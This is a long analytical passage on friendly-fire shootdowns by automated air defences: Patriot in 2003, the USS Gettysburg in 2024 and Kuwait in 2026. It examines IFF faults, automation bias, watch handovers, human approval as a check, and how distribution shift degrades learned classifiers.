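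Patriot's software classified the aircraft by comparing its flight path and other features with stored criteria. The criteria drew on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were very broad, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The RAF board thought the criteria should have covered only the threat known to exist in Iraq. The software had already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its criteria, so the crew's own IFF check added little.

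The Tornado's IFF set had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit, so it could not answer the secure Mode 4 query. Coalition aircraft also used the unencrypted Mode 1, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. Loading them might not have saved the aircraft, since the fault may have disabled both modes.

The crew also had little outside information because the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working alone, not that it fired by itself. The board judged that a wider view of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set.

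Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to the board, if this crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. FlightGlobal described the operators as newly trained, while the board called them fully trained. Both can be true, because their training had focused on generic threats, not false alarms. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

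### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Later that month, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he took for an enemy missile site. The Patriot had mistakenly tracked his fighter, and he attacked a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. All three deaths came from the two shootdowns, but the F-16 incident gave Patriot crews and coalition pilots reason to fear each other. Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding American Patriots was one of his top concerns, UPI (2003) reported.

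On 2 April White was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk in one of two F/A-18s. According to Central Command's findings, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified a command center, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected what it took to be a missile and decided that the missile was aimed at it. The matching reports made all three crews more confident. The command center ordered two missiles launched, and White died.

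John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that after the Tornado's loss, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. No launcher could then fire until someone returned it to ready, which gave commanders a second look before each shot.

On 2 April radar interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, his order let the first available launcher fire. The interceptor turned on its own seeker near the expected target, found no missile there, and hit the F/A-18.

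The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to shoot. In Central Command's version, people ordered a launch at an aircraft they had misidentified. In Hawley's, the director did not know, or forgot under pressure, what his order would do. Central Command never explained how the operators could mistake a plane for a much faster missile, which favors Hawley's version. But his is a personal account, published 14 years later by someone who had long warned against automatic mode.

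In either account, the crews should have given the second battery's report less weight, because two radars of the same design running the same software can make the same mistake.

An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

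### How the Army learned to trust the system

Patriot's automatic mode came largely from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle once someone authorized it to start. That suited a nuclear war, in which few friendly aircraft would be in the way and commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, returning bombers and radar clutter. Hawley says its automatic mode still gave operators few chances to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

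Studies before Patriot entered service in 1984 found its automatic mode too brittle for use against aircraft. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use it.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because people could not manage so many steps so quickly. The Army was delighted with the results. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the missiles hit none, and confidence in the automatic mode grew. Even the success against Scuds was open to question. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed a long public dispute between the Army's own studies and an analysis by two MIT scientists.

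After 1991 the Army used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley warned against this in a 1992 paper, without effect. By 2002, Kahn and colleagues report, official guidance made automatic engagement the default. Training consisted largely of what the Army's board of inquiry later called "rote drills". Units judged crews by whether they completed the procedure, and those that did could join the duty rotation. A soldier could pass without ever practising what to do when the display was wrong.

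In this way an organisation can create automation bias in people who are not otherwise inclined to trust machines. A soldier who questioned a classification in 2003 would have been going against the default setting, the drills and the memory of a famous victory.

The Army's air defence chief, Major General Michael Vane, asked the Army Research Laboratory to look into the shootdowns. He worried about a lack of vigilance and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. In an e-mail that Hawley quotes, Vane described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

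The Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It thought the design would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for Iraq, where Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Those numbers explain how a system can seem extremely reliable and still be dangerous:

- Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000.
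- Hawley counts 11 engagements in the war, and two of the 11 hit friendly aircraft, or 18 percent.

Both figures describe the same two mistakes. A crew that has watched thousands of friendly flights pass without trouble will tend to think of the first figure, but the second is much more relevant when the system reports a missile. Enemy missiles were so rare that even a tiny error rate among friendly flights could make friendly aircraft a large share of the targets. The figures are rough because some flights never came near a Patriot and others passed within view of several.

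Training was only part of the problem. The Defense Science Board reported that the Mode 4 IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had had the will to fix it. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not reliably share or match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".

*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the shootdowns to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents. The Tornado case supports this quite well, since practice at the console could not have narrowed the criteria in the software. Hawley largely agrees, complaining that the Pentagon fixes requirements at the start and tests a system with its users when it is almost finished, too late for much redesign. But operators need more training to catch the errors of a poorly designed system,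 and the Army had given them less training.

### When approval adds nothing

Suppose a system recommends 11 shots, nine at missiles and two at friendly aircraft, as in Iraq. If a soldier approves all 11, the result is the same as in automatic mode, and both aircraft are lost. The approval takes a few seconds and makes a person accountable for the decision.

General suspicion is no better, because a soldier who rejects one recommendation in five at random will, on average, spare 0.4 aircraft and let 1.8 missiles through. Approval works as a check only if the soldier rejects wrong recommendations more often than right ones, which usually requires information the software lacks. In the Tornado case, battalion headquarters might have supplied that information if the battery had been properly connected to it. A crew that knew how broad the missile criteria were might also have doubted the classification.

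Hawley concludes that a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a fully automatic one, whatever mode it is in. He adds that Patriot has long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody has clearly defined. In practice, he says, it can mean little more than having someone at the console.

He is also unsure what adequate training would be. People are poor at watching a system that is nearly always right. Frequent simulator sessions are of limited help, because the rare, extreme situations in which a person must step in are also the hardest to simulate. These problems suggest that better training is not enough, since it can improve an operator's judgement about a doubtful track but can't keep the operator alert for 24 hours.

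### The Army and the Navy

Patriot and Aegis have very similar levels of automation, and Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services used them.

| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of fighting | Automatic engagement as the default in 2002 guidance | Decisions by people |
| Identifying a track | Crews tended to accept the system's answer | Several qualified sailors take part, even in an automatic mode |
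| Training | Rote drills, fast reactions, trust in the system | Warnings that equipment such as IFF may be faulty |
| Best-known failure | Crews acted on wrong classifications in 2003 | A crew reported a descent while its consoles showed a climb in 1988 |

The comparison is good evidence that an organisation can choose how far its people rely on a machine, but much weaker evidence that the Navy chose better. Patriot's main task in Iraq was stopping ballistic missiles, which leaves less time for discussion than most of what a ship's crew does. The Navy manual that warns about faulty IFF dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes, so it may reflect lessons from that disaster rather than earlier policy. Kahn and colleagues also do not give a rate of mistakes per engagement for either service.

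Adding people doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. On the Vincennes, a false report became more credible as it passed from person to person. In Central Command's account of White's death, the people at two batteries and a command center all reached the same wrong conclusion, and each group was reassured by the others' agreement. Assigning more sailors to a track helps if one of them has different information or feels free to disagree.

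### The cost of waiting

Hesitating to fire can also kill people. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused any damage or loss of life. The coalition was worried about chemical warheads and wanted to hit the missiles at high altitude, which left crews even less time. The 2002 guidance for operators said they would have very little time to decide once the system classified a target as a ballistic missile.

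After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley believes this effectively took them out of the war, because a ballistic missile can arrive before permission does. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to stop, so the restriction was never tested. Hawley wants a high level of automation against a large salvo, because operators who insisted on examining every target could be overwhelmed.

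This reply is convincing for ballistic missiles but less so for the Tornado. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, and they would probably have seen the classification change if they had used more of it. But they couldn't have known that, and a real missile would have been heading for them.

Much of what would have helped could have been done before an engagement began. The Army could have narrowed the missile criteria and loaded the Mode 1 codes before the battery went on duty. Air planners could have routed returning aircraft around the batteries. The RAF commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry asked for an IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and for a cockpit warning that covers every kind of IFF failure. By Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director needed to know what "ready" meant in automatic mode, and he could have learned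 that weeks earlier.

### What the Army changed

Hawley thinks the Army's most important change was accepting that Patriot is not always right. The Army added oversight to engagement decisions and put cases like those of 2003 into its training. To correct for the old drills, instructors now encourage trainees to question a classification and show them how to query the system for evidence that supports or contradicts it.

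By 2017 the improvement was only partial. The Army had not made training much longer, and it had added most of the new material to old courses. Soldiers still left the console before they became really proficient, because the Army routinely rotated them into other jobs. The Army had not adopted the new approaches to training that researchers had recommended. The Air Force still had authority over Patriot's shots.

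Hawley also reports that crews testing new Patriot software still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when a test departed from its script and showed them something they had not trained for. If so, soldiers had learned to handle the false alarms covered in training better than new ones. Hawley is an experienced insider, but his account is based on observation rather than a controlled comparison of crews with the old and new training, and he gives no error rates.

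His remedy is for crews to work through hard cases over a long period until they know when to trust the system and when to check it more closely. He compares this with the wariness of air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier deck crews, who keep looking for small errors before they grow. He did not think Patriot units had reached that standard.

### Friendly fire over Kuwait in 2026

Allied air defences again fired on American aircraft in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters on the morning of 2 March, local time, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and CENTCOM said the cause was under investigation.

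The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists 81 American aircraft lost or damaged in the war and attributes only those three to friendly fire.

Neither account mentions a Patriot. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S* (2026) reports that unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the F-15Es. An Iranian drone had recently killed six American troops at a Kuwaiti port, and one source said the Kuwaiti forces were on edge when their radar picked up the jets. Central Command declined to say whether Kuwaiti aircraft were involved. If the Journal's sources are right, a pilot fired the missiles rather than a ground battery, so the incident would not be evidence of whether Patriot crews have become better at doubting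 their displays.

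## The USS Gettysburg and the jet it shot down in 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F fighters coming in to land on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed the first jet just after its two airmen had ejected, and the other narrowly missed the second jet. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking shipping for about a year.

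The Gettysburg was an Aegis ship like the Vincennes, but much more modern. It was the first cruiser of its class to go through a deep modernisation, which upgraded its air defences, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. It also commanded air defence for the Truman's strike group, made up of the carrier, its aircraft and its escorts.

In December 2025 the Navy released a 152-page command investigation with many of the conclusions blacked out. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shooting to too little training together, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for a subordinate insisting that something is wrong until somebody acts on it. The Navy's summary does not mention equipment, although the investigators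 described weeks of failures in the systems that tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones.

### The returning aircraft

The strike group had been in the Red Sea for about a week, and the Gettysburg had rejoined it on 18 December. At about 5 p.m. on 21 December the carrier launched the group's first strikes on Houthi targets. (Times are Greenwich time, which the Navy calls Zulu. It was already 22 December in the Red Sea when the cruiser fired.)

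The cruiser took no part in planning the strikes. Investigators found that members of its watch team did not understand the timing, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Air Force Times reports that the carrier's air wing had prepared its own air defence briefing but did not get full approval for it from the air and missile defence commander or send it to every unit involved.

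The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. The carrier group's ships and aircraft spent several hours fighting off cruise missiles and attack drones, as Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment*. Commanders reassigned jets from the strike to hunt incoming weapons. Captain Justin Hodges, who commanded the Gettysburg, told investigators that the reassignment surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern.

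Later the carrier recalled those jets. Some messages went unacknowledged as the aircraft returned, and people on the Gettysburg came to believe all the friendly aircraft had landed. Around the same time, the combat information center changed watch and the ship landed its helicopter. The two jets still in the air appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown".

The first jet was a tanker that had just refuelled the second. It was returning, although Central Command said that day that it had just taken off (Fortune, 2024). The tanker's crew saw the Gettysburg launch a missile and assumed it was aimed at a drone they had also been looking for. Then the missile turned towards them, and they ejected.

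About a minute later, the crew of the second jet saw another missile turn toward them. The pilot lit the afterburners and waited with a hand on the ejection handle. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet and went into the sea.

Sources differ on why the missile missed. The aircrew saw its motor burn out, while according to an Associated Press report in The Durango Herald, the ship stopped it shortly before impact. Both could be true if somebody on the cruiser cut off the missile's guidance. In that case, at least one person on board recognised the mistake in time to correct it.

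### Nearly five minutes

The strike group's staff first saw a sign of trouble at 11:25 p.m., when the staff lawyer noticed friendly, or "blue", symbols on a contact the force had been treating as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain, who oversees the fight on the admiral's behalf, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

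An immediate order could not have saved the first jet, but it might have stopped the second launch about a minute later. The investigators found that the admiral should have stepped in to prevent that launch, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Every other returning aircraft was at risk during the remaining minutes. The cruiser targeted a third jet but never fired at it.

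TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. So some people were probably trying to stop the shooting while the officer whose order would have ended it had not given one.

The strike group's division of authority made this delay more dangerous. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, explains in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that the admiral's staff use "command by negation", meaning the air defence commander acts on his own judgement unless the admiral or the battle watch captain overrules him. This is like having a human on the loop, with a ship's captain in place of the machine. The firing continues if the supervisor is confused, because silence counts as consent.

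### What each fault did to the screen

The Gettysburg had several ways to recognise a friendly jet. The simplest was IFF Mode 5, an encrypted query that only friendly military aircraft can answer. The jets also broadcast their position and identity over Link 16, a data network that connects ships and aircraft. A separate network, the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), lets ships use each other's radar tracks. An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft was also watching from above. All of these had problems in the weeks or hours before the shooting.

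| System | What went wrong | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Old replies stayed on the screen, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and replies failed to match up with CEC tracks | Several sailors knew that it failed often, but the sailors on watch did not know it was failing then |
| Link 16 | The network dropped out repeatedly, and the ship had a fault with the aircraft's identity messages | Its performance had been noticeably poor for weeks, but the watch believed it was working |
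| CEC | IFF replies did not match its tracks. Eyer says the whole network was down | Eyer says the ship knew and did not report it |
| The ship's own SPY-1 radar | The crew reduced its coverage so that the helicopter could land | The crew did this deliberately, as a routine precaution |
| The E-2D's radar | It malfunctioned | The public accounts do not make this clear |

These faults would have affected the picture in different ways. A stale IFF reply can make an operator think the system is working, because something is still on the display. A missing Mode 5 reply makes a friendly jet look the same as an aircraft that cannot answer. If the reply arrives but does not match the shared track, the ship has the necessary evidence, but an operator who selects the track may not see it. The investigators also recorded "spiral tracks", apparently meaning that the system plotted positions that curled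 away from the aircraft's real path.

Link 16 went down at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9 p.m., more than two hours before the shooting, so the outage alone can't explain why the jets were "unknown" at 11:25. The investigators' list of the ship's deficiencies includes a problem with Precise Participant Location and Identification, the Link 16 message in which an aircraft reports who and where it is. Such a fault could hide a jet even with the network running. Eyer also mentions a report that the aircraft was not transmitting on Link 16 at all, which would put the fault in the jet, but the investigators' wording suggests it was in the ship.

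The radar reduction also made it harder to keep aircraft correctly identified. A cruiser shuts down much of its radar coverage when its helicopter lands, because the beam could harm the helicopter. The ship may then lose track of other aircraft in that part of the sky. When the radar comes back on, the system detects those aircraft as new objects and may lose correct identities assigned earlier.

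According to Eyer, at least one operator got a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. When the radar detected the jet again, somebody labelled it a "vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming missile. Eyer writes that another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the ship's computer. He also says a woman on the carrier reported on the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but too quietly or too few times for anyone to act on it.

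Eyer's essay calls for some caution because he relied on unnamed sources, wrote it about nine months before the Navy released its findings, and argues that the Navy tends to blame captains for wider failures. Still, the investigators later confirmed several of his main points, including the missing Mode 5 replies, the trouble with identity messages and the reduced radar coverage. The public parts of their findings do not confirm a complete loss of CEC, but they do show that IFF replies failed to match CEC tracks, which suggests the network was working badly at least part of the time. Business Insider reports that the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system early in the deployment, which affected tracking and identification.

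All the IFF and data-link faults in these accounts could make a friendly jet look unknown, but none would have made a missile look friendly. If the errors had occurred randomly in both directions, the crew might have noticed contradictions on their screens. Instead, the display lacked signs of a friendly aircraft, as it also should when a missile is approaching.

Eyer says that Mode 5 IFF replies, Link 16 identity messages and reports of radar emissions all got held up in the same part of Aegis, the command and decision subsystem. If he is right, an officer who received no IFF reply and no Link 16 message might think that two independent checks had failed to identify the aircraft as friendly, when both failures had the same cause. Similarly, two Patriot batteries running the same software could report the same false missile.

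The shared fault would also have disabled the last automatic safeguard. According to Eyer, Aegis sends a Mode 5 query before any missile shot and blocks the launch if it receives a friendly reply. The fault would have kept a valid reply from reaching the right part of the system, so the automatic check would have failed because it relied on the same reply as the captain.

The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed to the shooting, which is hard to reconcile with the radar and IFF malfunctions the same article describes. The statement might mean that nothing broke in the missile or its launcher, since a senior officer told TWZ that the IFF problem was in software and affected ships across the fleet.

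### A handover at the worst moment

Nobody on watch during the shooting knew that the IFF system was not working, even though other sailors had seen it fail repeatedly. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), one account of the investigation said the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day. That would be about once every two hours, so most watches would have had at least one breakdown.

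This knowledge was most likely lost at the change of watch. A sailor taking over a console can see its tracks, but the console did not show most of the useful facts that night: which jets were still flying, how long the IFF replies had been unreliable, and which part of the sky the radar had stopped covering for the helicopter. The incoming sailor learns these only if the outgoing one passes them on, and a tired sailor who has restarted the same equipment all week may no longer think it worth mentioning.

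Crews have to change watch even during a long attack, and on 21 December the handover coincided with the return of the jets and the radar reduction. The people who had followed the jets through the evening left just as the ship lost part of its radar picture, so a jet that reappeared afterwards would have been new to both the system and the sailor looking at it. A ship can reduce this danger by waiting until the aircraft have landed before changing watch, or by having the two watches agree on how many friendly aircraft are still airborne. The Gettysburg's crew could not easily have made that count, because they had not understood the plan for the aircraft's return.

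Business Insider reports only that the investigators thought fatigue might have played a role, and Task & Purpose quotes them on "physiological and psychological factors" that may have reduced the watch's grasp of events. The people around a tired officer might not have noticed the fatigue, since exhaustion in Calfee and Rowe's simulation caused many more mistakes but little delay.

### Why nobody insisted

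The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that he had low awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They said that earlier actions and decisions "both in and beyond his control" had constrained him.

One of those constraints was that the ship had rarely worked with the carrier and its aircraft. The Gettysburg operated with the strike group on seven of the 45 days before the shooting. Before the deployment, a shortage of refuelling ships on the American east coast had cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days. According to Air Force Times, a strike group official told investigators that the group had gone down a list of tasks and never had the chance to find out what didn't work and try it another way.

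This training matters for identification because much of what an officer knows about friendly aircraft comes from habit. A crew that has watched the same air wing return many times knows roughly what height and speed to expect, how tankers trail behind the rest, and whom to call when the number of aircraft is wrong. The Gettysburg's crew had spent most of the previous six weeks practising with other ships or alone. They had also been in combat, which had taught them to expect missiles.

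The investigators found that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" but failed to give the forceful backup they had trained and qualified to give. The staff lawyer's display showed the contact as friendly. If Eyer is right, an IFF console and an electronic warfare console on the cruiser also showed it as friendly at different times, and a woman on the carrier said by radio that it was friendly.

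Eyer's description of the radar-emissions operator is the clearest example of missing forceful backup. The operator made a correct identification and entered it into the computer, which is a reasonable way to report it. Forceful backup would have meant noticing that the track's label had not changed and telling the captain out loud. That takes some confidence, because a junior sailor would be contradicting the whole room during what everybody believed was a missile attack.

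It also takes time, and once the watch had decided that the jets were missiles, they probably thought they had only about a minute to act. The aircraft were friendly, so there was no real deadline. The investigators correctly found that there was enough time, but it would have been difficult for anyone in the room to know that.

Training everyone to be more insistent is not enough, because it will strengthen mistaken reports as well as correct ones. On the Vincennes, Rogers heard one man insist that the aircraft was diving and another suggest that it was an airliner, and only the second was right. An objection is more useful when it includes something the listener can check, such as "I had a Mode 5 reply on this aircraft four minutes ago", and when the officer in charge has practised pausing to check it.

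The investigators wrote that the watchstanders had trained and certified in forceful backup, but they also listed inadequate proficiency among the causes, both on the ship and across the force. Eyer says the Gettysburg's performance in pre-deployment training would have failed in the 2000s, but the ship passed because the Navy had too few cruisers to hold one back. Eyer is an outsider, and the Navy has published no scores to test the claim. But even on the official account, certification did not show how the crew would behave when their displays were misleading.

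### Was this automation bias?

Investigators partly blamed the crew's over-reliance on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. The Associated Press report in The Durango Herald also describes poorly trained sailors who relied too much on technology. Air Force Times quotes the investigators describing an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

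That belief fits the definition of automation bias. But in the published accounts, the Gettysburg's displays showed the jets only as "unknown", and people concluded that they were missiles, whereas Patriot's software in 2003 labeled aircraft as missiles itself. The Gettysburg error is closer to an omission error. No friendly symbol appeared, so the crew did not look for a friendly aircraft.

A missing IFF reply should count for less when the equipment fails more often. As a hypothetical example, suppose working equipment gets a reply from 99 friendly jets in 100, and a missile never replies. Silence is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a jet. If faults hide the replies of 30 jets in 100, it is only about three times as likely.

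Suppose also that returning jets outnumber missiles by ten to one. A silent contact is then a missile about 91 percent of the time with working equipment, but only 25 percent of the time with the faulty equipment. A crew that does not know about the fault will assume that a silent contact is probably a missile when it is more likely to be a friendly jet.

The crew's expectations also affected how they judged a contact. The watch believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. If that were true, an unknown contact heading for the ships could not be a friendly jet, and it would be suspicious whether or not IFF worked. A jet descending towards a carrier flies towards the same ships that a missile would target. The crew had also spent hours under attack from an enemy who had already responded faster than they expected, and Business Insider reports some confusion about whether the attack had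 ended.

This resembles the scenario fulfilment suggested for the Vincennes, but the evidence is weaker in one respect, because no published record shows the Gettysburg's crew contradicting their own consoles. An ambiguous contact is easier to misread honestly than an altitude that is plainly increasing, as it was in the Vincennes case.

The rules of the fight may also have led the crew to shoot at a jet it considered "unknown". Eyer writes that the group was at its highest level of air warning, at which defending ships must destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Failing to identify a jet is then enough to make it a target, so a crew with no particular bias could still fire at one whose reply the software had lost.

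The captain lacked information he needed. His systems did not show the jets' identity, he had not taken part in the planning, and his team did not tell him what he needed to know. The information was available elsewhere in the strike group, where other people knew the jets' identity and at least one other display showed it. The investigators judged the decision against the "totality of information available" to the captain. That is a demanding standard, because an investigator with months to read the logs can gather information that no officer saw all at once.

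The evidence best supports a combination of misplaced trust and expectation. Investigators directly documented the crew's trust in IFF and Link 16, which explains why they gave so much weight to the missing replies. The belief that all the jets had landed, reinforced by hours of real attacks, explains why they took an unknown contact for a missile. Either error alone would have been less dangerous. If the crew had known that five jets were still in the air, they would have had a reason to question the missing replies. Knowing that their IFF was failing would have given them a reason to check whether all the jets had landed.

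Several sailors had watched IFF fail, so the crew had the knowledge it needed to calibrate its trust, but it failed to pass that knowledge to the people on watch. One could reasonably object that the first error was not a bias, since people cannot adjust their trust in a machine for a fault nobody has told them about. Eyer says the Navy's engineers delivered the software with significant known faults and did not disclose them to the ship, but the sailors who had seen IFF fail could tell it was unreliable without knowing the cause.

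The fleet's experience is also evidence against a purely technical explanation. More than 30 American warships fought in these operations, and the senior officer told TWZ that the IFF problem existed "across the board". Other crews presumably met similar faults without shooting down a friendly jet, though some may only have been lucky. Business Insider reported that a German warship targeted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone by mistake in February 2024, and that the drone survived because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

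### Repairs and retraining

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, and officials told TWZ that this included work on the fleet-wide IFF problem. The Navy had also started 15 training initiatives, led by the Naval Surface and Mine Warfare Development Center. A new Office of Warfighting Advantage is responsible for incorporating lessons from accidents into future training, Breaking Defense reports. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of units so they could change their own procedures.

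Fixing the software is the most direct of these measures, because when a jet's reply reaches the screen, its safety does not depend on someone having the courage to speak up. But the fix will not help with the next unknown fault. For that, a crew needs a routine for reporting failures and telling the next watch about them. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame when he signed off the investigation. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group from poor equipment and limited proficiency, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged a more questioning attitude.

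The Navy has mainly reported how many training changes it has made. An outsider judging those changes would want to know whether crews now practise with IFF replies missing, whether instructors hide a fault during a change of watch, and how often a junior sailor succeeds in stopping a wrong shot. A senior official told reporters that he could not say with full confidence that the Navy had dealt with everything that could happen. He also said that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled, which will make it harder to give tired crews rest or more practice.

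The Navy has kept the disciplinary results secret. Hodges gave up command in January 2025, and news reports say the Navy "relieved" him. Eyer says the Navy did not fire him and that he left in a change of command before the investigation was finished. The Navy also uses "relieved" for an officer who hands over a ship in the normal way, so the word doesn't show whether he was punished. The secrecy had already caused trouble inside the air wing. Accounts by the aircrew appeared on social media before the Navy released anything, and investigators found that the airmen were upset because they saw nobody acting to prevent another shooting.

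## When the opponent changes its pattern

On the USS Gettysburg, equipment faults hid the signs of a friendly aircraft. A machine in full working order can become just as unreliable when the contacts it detects no longer resemble those on which its training data or rules were based. Engineers call this change distribution shift.

### Why the crew gets no warning

A learned classifier is trained on recordings that people have labelled, such as radar tracks or underwater sounds. The software adjusts a large set of numbers until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. This produces a boundary between "hostile" and "harmless" based on whatever features happened to separate the examples, perhaps speed, height or the rhythm of a propeller. The classifier puts every new contact on one side or the other. A drone that flies lower and slower than any in the recordings may fall well within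 the harmless side, and the display will then show it the same way it shows a seabird.

When no known pattern fits a contact, the system gives an answer anyway, which Jatho and Kroll (2022) call "knowledgeless, baseless guidance" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a prize essay in the US Naval Institute's magazine. They also point out that image-recognition models usually score lower on new pictures, even those from the same source as their training data, and that people's accuracy does not drop this way. Some loss of accuracy is therefore normal before an opponent has done anything.

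Hand-written rules, which Aegis relies on heavily, also go out of date. But an officer can read a rule that covers aircraft above a certain speed and see that it leaves out slower ones, whereas nobody can read a trained network's decision boundary that way.

An operator's habits fail for much the same reason. After weeks of watching one kind of drone, a sailor recognises it at a glance, but has learned only what those drones looked like. The sailor may then misread a new contact as the one they expect, an error called scenario fulfilment, which specialists suggested had occurred aboard the Vincennes. The operator and the software have often learned from the same contacts, so they tend to misjudge the same new ones. An operator who looks mainly at what the software flags also gets little practice on the contacts it ignores.

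People have one advantage over the machine in that they can notice something odd without knowing what it is. Jatho and Kroll say people have a rough sense of their own uncertainty and can cope with unfamiliar scenes. Disuse weakens that ability, much as satellite navigation has weakened people's sense of direction. Jatho and Kroll also imagine a targeting system that is right 98 percent of the time in tests, compared with 88 percent for a trained person, and ask whether anyone under fire would question it. Deferring to the system is sensible as long as contacts resemble those in the tests, but the operator can't tell from the test score when they no longer do.

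### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented and describe no real system. A ship meets 1,000 contacts in a week, and 10 of them are hostile. Its software flags 90 percent of the hostile contacts and 2 percent of the other 990:

- 0.90 × 10 = 9 correct alerts
- 0.02 × 990 = 19.8, or about 20 false alerts

The crew sees about 29 alerts, nine of them correct, and the software misses one hostile contact. Then the opponent changes its speed, height or route, and the software flags only 40 percent of the hostile contacts, so correct alerts fall to four. The crew still sees about 20 false alerts because the harmless traffic has not changed.

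| | Before the change | After the change | After the change, with 250 more harmless contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| False alerts | about 20 | about 20 | about 25 |
| All alerts | about 29 | about 24 | about 29 |
| Hostile contacts missed | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 31% | 17% | 14% |
| Share of all contacts sorted correctly | 97.9% | 97.4% | 97.5% |

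A drop of five alerts would look like a quiet week, because the number of false alerts typically varies by four or five from one week to the next by chance. After four weeks the shortfall would be about twice the usual chance variation, enough to make an analyst suspicious, but by then 24 hostile contacts would have passed without an alert. If traffic also grew by 250 fishing boats and airliners, their false alerts would make up the shortfall, and the analyst would lose even that clue.

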